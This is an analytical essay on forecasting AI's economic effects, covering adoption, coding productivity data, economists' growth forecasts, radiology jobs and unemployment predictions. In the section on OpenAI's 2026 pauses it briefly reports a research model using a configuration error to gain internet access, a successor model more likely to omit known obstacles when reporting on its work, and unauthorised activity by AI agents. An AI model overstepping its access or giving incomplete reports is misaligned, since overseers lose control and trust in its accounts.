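The forecasts for 2020 therefore misjudged the cars' capability as well as the speed of adoption. Driving well in a demonstration does not show that a car can do what a taxi service needs, and much of the delay came before the capability was complete. Forecasters can make the same mistake with AI agents when they treat a 50% or 80% success rate in a test as the starting point for adoption. But an office assistant's mistakes usually do less harm than a car's, and it needs no fleet, so AI in offices should not take as long.

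### Fast availability, slower adoption

For chatbots and coding tools, availability is now the shortest stage. AI companies can add a new capability almost immediately to products that hundreds of millions of people use. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet had to wait for computers to become affordable, and many learned to use it at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. With AI, people have to decide whether to use a new capability as soon as they hear of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why AI seems to spread so much faster than earlier technologies, and they accept that immediate availability has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

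People usually cite ChatGPT as evidence of rapid adoption because it reached 100 million users in about two months. According to the guide, it then took about another year to reach 200 million, since the curious early users had already joined. The guide also reports that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began switching between models automatically. Having to choose a model from a menu had apparently deterred many users, and OpenAI could fix that by changing the product. A delay caused by a court or a hospital's procedures would be much harder to remove.

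User numbers from ChatGPT's early years also understate the pace of later growth. Leading AI companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold during 2025, which means customers were using AI much more or paying much more for what they used.

Generative AI use still looks much more widespread when measured by number of users than by share of working time. In a presentation of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan shows figures indicating that 40% of American adults use generative AI, but that it assists only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now old, and later estimates of the work-hours share for 2024 are near or slightly above the top of that range.

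The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a median forecast that AI would be used in only 10.1% of work hours in 2030, compared with LEAP's 18%. Starting from the 2024 estimate of 3.35% that Karger and colleagues give, that share would have to grow about 32% a year to reach LEAP's forecast and about 20% a year to reach the economists'. Neither rate is extraordinary for a new technology. The economists expect the share to reach 40% by 2050, so they expect most of the growth to come after 2030, beyond the period that a five-year forecast made now would cover.

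### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is the best place to look for effects because programmers adopted AI early and GitHub, a website where they store and share code, records each step of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers who used GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards.

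The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a task and work on it alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
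| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at nearly every step toward a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, where zero would mean that extra output from AI is useless without extra human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, that elasticity gives

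Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is the output of one step, A is what arrives from the step before and H is human effort. All three start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and people work no harder, Y rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of A would raise Y only to 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity, but the ceiling exists with any weights as long as the step needs some human effort.

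Demirer and colleagues then looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. More of the new apps also fail to find even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover good ones, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

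The study may overstate the effect of AI tools, because developers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just as they start a big project. The researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. They could not measure software quality directly or see most programs that companies write for their own use, which is where much of the benefit could be. Other studies disagree even about the first step, whether AI makes developers more productive. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, and other studies that found gains of 35% to 40%.

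*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), based on 30 million commits by 160,000 developers, finds a much smaller effect on coding activity than the 180% rise in commits found by Demirer and colleagues. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the US, and that this has raised quarterly output by 3.6%. Much of the difference may be because Demirer and colleagues measured what happens to developers who take up successive tools, including recent agents.

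### Why economists expect fast AI and ordinary growth

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61%, yet their median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year, only slightly above the 2.4% average of the previous five years. Their forecast is modestly higher than most official and private ones, which are about 2%.

These answers look contradictory until one sees how little growth the economists expect even from rapid progress. Their median forecasts of annual growth to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting them by the economists' average probabilities gives

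0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

An average of medians is only approximate, but it shows that the forecasts are consistent with each other. The economists' most common explanation for why powerful AI would add so little was slow and uneven diffusion, and they often cited electrification, cars or personal computers as examples. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

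Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the economists' 2030 growth forecasts into four parts. About 79% came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and about 5% from their uncertainty about which scenario would happen. Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about the chances of the scenarios for only 0.3%. On these figures, economists disagree about what capable AI will do to the economy but hardly at all about how soon it will arrive.

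The 0.3% is small even though the economists disagreed about the pace of progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of less than 7%, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If they all expected it to add ten points, the same disagreement about its probability would produce 100 times as much variance in the forecasts. Someone at an AI company who expects explosive growth may therefore disagree with a typical economist about both the pace of progress and its effect on growth.

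The method also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about effects. A rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that this accounts for about two of the 16 points. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who imagine different abilities under the label "rapid" will seem to disagree about economics. They think this mattered little, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions made the same change, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

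Some evidence suggests that economic forecasts don't respond much to news about capabilities. In February 2026, LEAP's panelists gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this survey's respondents had, but their economic forecasts were about the same. The forecasters may have been reasoning soundly about diffusion, or they may have anchored on past growth. Karger and colleagues displayed past growth prominently beside each question and accept that respondents may have stayed too close to it.

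### Whether AI can speed up its own spread

AI might help with the work that delays its own adoption, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them. OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit AI into their operations. If AI could do those engineers' jobs, many more firms could adapt at once. AI could also review the code that now waits for human reviewers. New firms could organise their work around AI from the start, just as builders of new factories had no reason to choose steam, and take business from older firms.

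Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI's design does not remove obstacles outside it, such as laws, institutions and people's habits. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Their reply is persuasive for a hospital or an air traffic authority, but weaker for software firms, where the obstacles are mostly tasks that a more capable AI might do.

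Data from the GitHub study can be used to check whether newer tools are removing the later bottlenecks. If they were, the gain in releases would move closer to the gain in commits with each generation. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, so the gain in releases was a little over a quarter of the gain in commits. For all three generations together, the gains were 180% and 30%, a ratio of one to six. On a logarithmic scale the ratio falls less, from 31% to 25%. AI is producing more finished software than before, but there is no sign so far that the human steps limit it less. This could change within a year, because the newest agents have had little time to affect releases.

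Evidence from outside programming would be even more useful. For example, each new capability might take less time than the last to reach a given share of work hours, or use might start growing as fast in hospitals and courts as in software firms. Firms might also begin to sell noticeably more than similar firms without AI within a year or two of adopting it. A rise in the number of users would be much weaker evidence, since ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users before most firms had changed how they work.

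If AI speeds up its own adoption, the wait for a capability and the wait for its adoption are positively correlated. Effects could then come very soon after a fast advance in capability, or very late if the advance is slow. A forecaster who treats the two waits as independent will give both outcomes too little probability.

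## Why some projected effects never arrive

A lognormal curve spreads all of a forecaster's probability over future dates, so anyone who uses one assumes that the milestone will arrive eventually. Some milestones never do. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a treatment cures some patients for good while the others relapse sooner or later, and they handle it with a mixture cure model. For a milestone, the model is

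S(t) = c + (1 − c) × L(t)

where S(t) is the chance that the milestone has not arrived after t years, c is the chance that it never will, and L(t) is the chance that it takes longer than t years if it does arrive eventually.

The LEAP panel's AGI forecast is close to this form, with an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a separate set of dates for when it would arrive in that case. The other 20% includes both c, the chance that AGI never arrives, and the chance that it arrives after 2100.

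Forecasters should usually give an effect a higher chance of never arriving than the capability behind it, because the capability must arrive first and later steps can still fail. Suppose a capability has a 95% chance of ever arriving, firms then have a 90% chance of adopting it widely, and wide adoption has a 70% chance of producing the projected effect. The effect then has about a 60% chance of ever arriving.

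### How much a missed date reveals

Suppose a forecaster gives an effect a 20% chance of never arriving and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance of arriving within five years. The chance that it has not arrived after five years is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If five years pass without it, the chance that it never arrives is, by Bayes' rule, 0.2/0.6, or one third, so a late arrival is still twice as likely as no arrival.

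The table continues the example. It assumes that each further five years would bring half of the remaining eventual arrivals.

| Years with no arrival | Chance of "never" | Chance of arrival in the next five years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | year 7 |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | year 15 |
| 10 | 50% | 25% | none |
| 15 | 67% | 17% | none |
| 20 | 80% | 10% | none |

If the effect were certain to arrive eventually and had a constant yearly chance of doing so, the median wait would stay at five years. Here the effect may never arrive, so the median wait grows with each year that passes without it. After ten such years there is no median date, because the effect no longer has a better than even chance of ever arriving. The probability that it never arrives would reach 90% after about 26 years without an arrival.

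A missed forecast date is much stronger evidence that an effect will never arrive if the forecast was narrow. Suppose a forecaster gives an effect a 20% chance of never arriving and, if it does arrive, a 95% chance of doing so within five years. If five years pass without it, the chance that it never arrives rises to 83%.

Waiting is also a poor way to tell whether an effect will never arrive or will just arrive very late. A lognormal curve with a median of 7.1 years and a spread of 1.37 has no probability of "never", yet it gives the same chances of no arrival after five and ten years as the cure model in the example above. Even after 20 years the chances are close, at 22% for the lognormal curve and 25% for the cure model. If the effect had not arrived by then, someone using the lognormal curve would be certain that it was still coming, while someone using the cure model would see only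 a 20% chance of that. Evidence about what is blocking an effect can settle such a disagreement much sooner than more waiting.

### Better tools and more radiologists

Sometimes the capability arrives, but growing demand or the job's other tasks offset its effect. A well-known forecast about radiology may have failed in this way. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. According to The New Republic, he said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "It might be 10 years."

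Hinton's five-year date applied only to what AI would be able to do. His advice to stop training radiologists implied a separate claim about jobs, that hospitals would stop needing them. Later accounts often merge the two claims. For instance, Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* describes a prediction that computers would replace radiologists within five years. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction from the advice and recalls that neither of the AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

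The capability claim is hard to grade because Hinton named no test and no type of scan. He may have been right for some scans if he meant finding one kind of abnormality in one kind of image, but he was wrong about the five years if he meant the whole job. A radiologist in training wrote in The New Republic eight years after the forecast that deep learning still couldn't do it. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a tool at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image she examines. That is good evidence that AI speeds up part of the work, but not that it interprets scans better than she does. According to The Decoder, Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and overestimated the speed of change. He still thinks he was right about the direction, with AI making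 radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

The evidence on jobs is clearer. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% after 2016, to 400. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, puts the average radiologist's salary in 2025 at $571,000. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the US government projects 5% growth in radiology employment between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Nothing here suggests that the profession is shrinking, though one hospital group's staffing and an official projection are not a full count of radiologists.

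Radiologists told CNN that growing demand for imaging and an ageing population had probably caused the growth in jobs. Rising demand can cancel out a gain in speed. For example, if radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans and AI halves that part, each scan takes 20% less of their time. A 25% rise in the number of scans then brings their total work back to its original level (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Karger and colleagues note that standard economic models don't predict whether rapid technological change raises or lowers employment in the short run, partly because automating some tasks often makes others more valuable.

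A growing workforce doesn't prove that AI had no effect, however. If the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff would have grown by 70% without AI, then it is about 9% smaller than it would have been. Employment could also still fall. A forecaster who began with the assumptions in the table would now, ten years after Hinton spoke, consider a late fall and no fall equally likely.

### Replacement and prohibition

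A different technology can also end up serving the purpose a forecaster had in mind. AT&T began selling its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera, in 1970, but dropped it after finding very few customers. Video calls became common decades later, on computers and mobile phones that people had bought mainly for other reasons. Forecasts that most people would make video calls therefore came true late, but forecasts of a videophone in most homes never did. AI forecasts that name a product, such as a household robot or a particular kind of assistant, carry the same risk.

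Laws can stop a technology that already works. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of likely innovations included mining with nuclear explosives. The United States tested nuclear explosives for civil engineering and for releasing natural gas until the 1970s, so the basic capability existed. But a 1963 treaty had banned any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, which ruled out many large projects. Fallout, cost and public opposition also counted against the idea, so nobody can attribute its failure to the treaty alone.

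A ban is much stronger evidence than a missed date that an effect will never arrive, but it rarely makes that certain. Governments repeal laws, and a technology that one country bans may spread in another. A forecast should therefore state where an effect is supposed to happen.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI developers can also hold back a capability, as OpenAI did in 2026. Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks in the summer after finding security risks in Astra, its next model. In September it paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. That was 11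 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 1.4% of a five-year window. They could change whether a forecast came true only if the milestone was due within weeks of the cut-off. More pauses may follow, though. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

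OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that the safety tests it failed included tests of honesty. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to the date on its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A forecast that GPT-6.1 Astra would be released to the public may never come true, while a forecast that the public would get a better model than GPT-6 Astra in October was wrong by between two and seven weeks.

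The new model's release doesn't show that OpenAI solved the problem that led it to withhold GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation, which included "how it communicates back to the user" about its work. But Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI may have improved on GPT-6.1 without returning to GPT-6 Astra's standard.

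These events are good evidence that a developer can delay a capability, but weak evidence that any developer will give one up. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI and Anthropic are in a heated battle for business customers, and the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. Restraint would keep a capability from ever arriving only if every company able to build it held back permanently, or if governments forced them to.

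### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A warning can lead people to prevent what it describes. Before 2000, engineers warned that many computers stored the year as two digits and would fail when 1999 ended. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures followed. The repairs prevented some failures. But countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems, so the warnings were probably too strong.

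Forecasters who expect people to act on their numbers have an awkward problem, which a small example shows. Suppose a harm has a 60% chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 15% chance if they act. Suppose also that the chance that they act is equal to the published forecast, p. The true chance of harm is then

0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.15 × p = 0.6 − 0.45p

Suppose a harm has a 60% chance of occurring without action and a 15% chance with it. If a forecaster publishes 60%, the forecast makes action more likely and the true chance falls to 33%, so over many such cases the forecasts will look too pessimistic. Only a forecast of 41% would match the true chance after publication. But publishing 41% instead of 60% would make action less likely and the harm more likely. It is better to publish both conditional forecasts, so that readers can see what action would achieve and a scorer can later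 use the one that applies.

Hinton's advice may have had a small effect of this kind. The radiologist who wrote in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. If many others did the same, radiologists would have become scarcer and better paid, the opposite of what Hinton's advice implied. But a few acquaintances don't show that this happened on any scale.

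### When the measure disappears

Some forecasts are never settled because people stop measuring the outcome. This could happen to LEAP's FrontierMath forecast for 2030, because Epoch AI has since corrected the test. If nobody tests AI on the original problems in 2030, a scorer will have to accept the corrected version or drop the question. LEAP's scenario question could also go unsettled, since it depends on enough panelists voting at the end of 2030.

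Statisticians call a case censored when observation stops before the outcome is known. They can safely leave out censored cases if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the outcome. AI tests often don't meet that condition, because their owners tend to retire them when scores are near the top. Suppose forecasters predict that scores on ten tests will reach 90% by 2030. Four do, two don't, and the owners retire the other four when scores reach 85%. Leaving out the retired tests gives a success rate of 67%. Counting them as failures gives 40%, and counting them as successes gives 80%.

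Official statistics last longer, but they change after publication. In December 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* (2026). A forecast of at least 50,000 new jobs would have been right until the revision made it badly wrong, so the rules for a forecasting question should say which release of the data counts.

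### Unemployment of 10% to 20%

In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI could push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. In an interview broadcast in November 2025, he again gave a range of one to five years, this time for significant effects on employment, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. Each statement needs its own deadline, because if readers treat the newer one as an update of the older one, the deadline could keep moving and never arrive.

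Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier (ConsumerAffairs, *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs*, 2026). The economist Luis Garicano, writing when the rate was 4.1%, sees no sign yet of the predicted upheaval (*Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*). Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market (reported in Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026).

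The lower unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks because about 1.04 million fewer people were working or looking for work than a year earlier. If all of them had stayed in the labor force and been unemployed, the rate would have been about 4.6%, slightly higher than the year before. Economists point to retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons for the decline, so it could be explained without AI. But the unemployment rate also excludes workers who lose their jobs to AI and stop looking for another. Counting the 5.5 million people who want a job but aren't classed as unemployed would raise the rate to about 7%, still well below Amodei's range.

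For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, with the labour force at its present size, about ten million more people would have to become unemployed, or roughly 240,000 a month. US unemployment has risen faster than that before, from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the recession that began at the end of 2007.

Only about an eighth of the window has passed. Suppose someone gave the forecast a 20% chance in May 2025 and thought unemployment was equally likely to reach 10% at any point in the window. The months since May 2026 would lower that chance only to about 18%. The actual drop should be somewhat larger, because unemployment normally climbs for months before reaching such a level, and there is no sign that it is climbing.

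Research on AI's effects so far is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davis, which found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable. AI is also adding some jobs for now. Spending on data-centre construction nearly doubled in the year to October 2026, and Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) cites this as one reason construction firms added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of the year, after cutting 4,000 in 2025. If companies finish or cancel those projects while AI is replacing office workers, construction hiring will no longer offset the loss of office jobs.

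In September 2026 Anthropic published three scenarios for the economy. In the most extreme, nearly one in five knowledge workers is out of a job by 2030, according to Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, an article critical of the industry. If 20% of knowledge workers were unemployed and everyone else's rate stayed at 4%, overall unemployment would reach 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, only if knowledge workers made up at least 37.5% of the labour force. So this scenario may only just reach his range.

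The unemployment rate in 2030 will not be enough on its own to judge Amodei's forecast. Unemployment reached nearly 15% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and another shock like that could push it to the level he forecast without AI being the cause. He also said "could", which gives no probability, so an ordinary rate in 2030 would not strictly contradict him, though it would count heavily against anyone who had treated the forecast as likely.

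### Misuse forecasts from 2018

An expired five-year outlook gives a better idea of what "late" and "never" look like in practice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), whose 26 authors included Amodei, came out in February 2018 and described ways people might use AI to cause harm. It covered technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that were plausible within five years. It sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones and gave no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration. It is still possible to look for at least one clear public case of each threat by February 2023.

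| Projected misuse | Kind | First clear public case |
|---|---|---|
| Fake audio or video used to deceive | Political | Within five years |
| Automated surveillance used to suppress dissent | Political | Within five years |
| Personalised scam messages written by AI in bulk | Digital | Mostly later |
| AI doing most of the work in a cyberattack | Digital | Later |
| Driverless vehicles used to deliver bombs | Physical | None |
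| Terrorist attacks with swarms of autonomous drones | Physical | None |

The political threats came first. In 2019 criminals reportedly imitated an executive's voice with AI to steal money from a British energy company, and in 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. By 2019 journalists had documented China's use of facial recognition to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

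Most of the digital threats needed better language models. ChatGPT came out less than three months before the five-year forecast window closed, and AI-written scams became much easier to produce afterwards. In November 2025, nearly three years after the window closed, Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign. A forecaster who concluded in 2023 that this threat would never arrive would have been wrong.

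These grades are generous because one case is enough to count. If a misuse had to be common to count, some of the early successes would become late ones. The outlook also covered only people who deliberately use AI to do harm. In 2026 OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its own AI agents, according to The Straits Times, and the outlook did not cover harm of that kind.

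Brundage and colleagues wrote partly to encourage prevention, so a threat that hasn't appeared may be one that somebody stopped. It may also have happened without anyone noticing. If each incident has a chance d of being recognised and reported as AI misuse, n independent incidents have a chance of

(1 − d)ⁿ

of leaving no public record at all. An AI-written scam looks much like any other, so d might be only 10%, and five such scams would have a 59% chance of leaving no record. A bomb in a driverless car would be very hard to miss. If d is 95%, even a single attack has only a 5% chance of going unrecorded. The lack of any report is therefore strong evidence that nobody has yet carried out such an attack. It is much weaker evidence about the future, since driverless taxis still operate only in certain cities and few people have had the chance to try.
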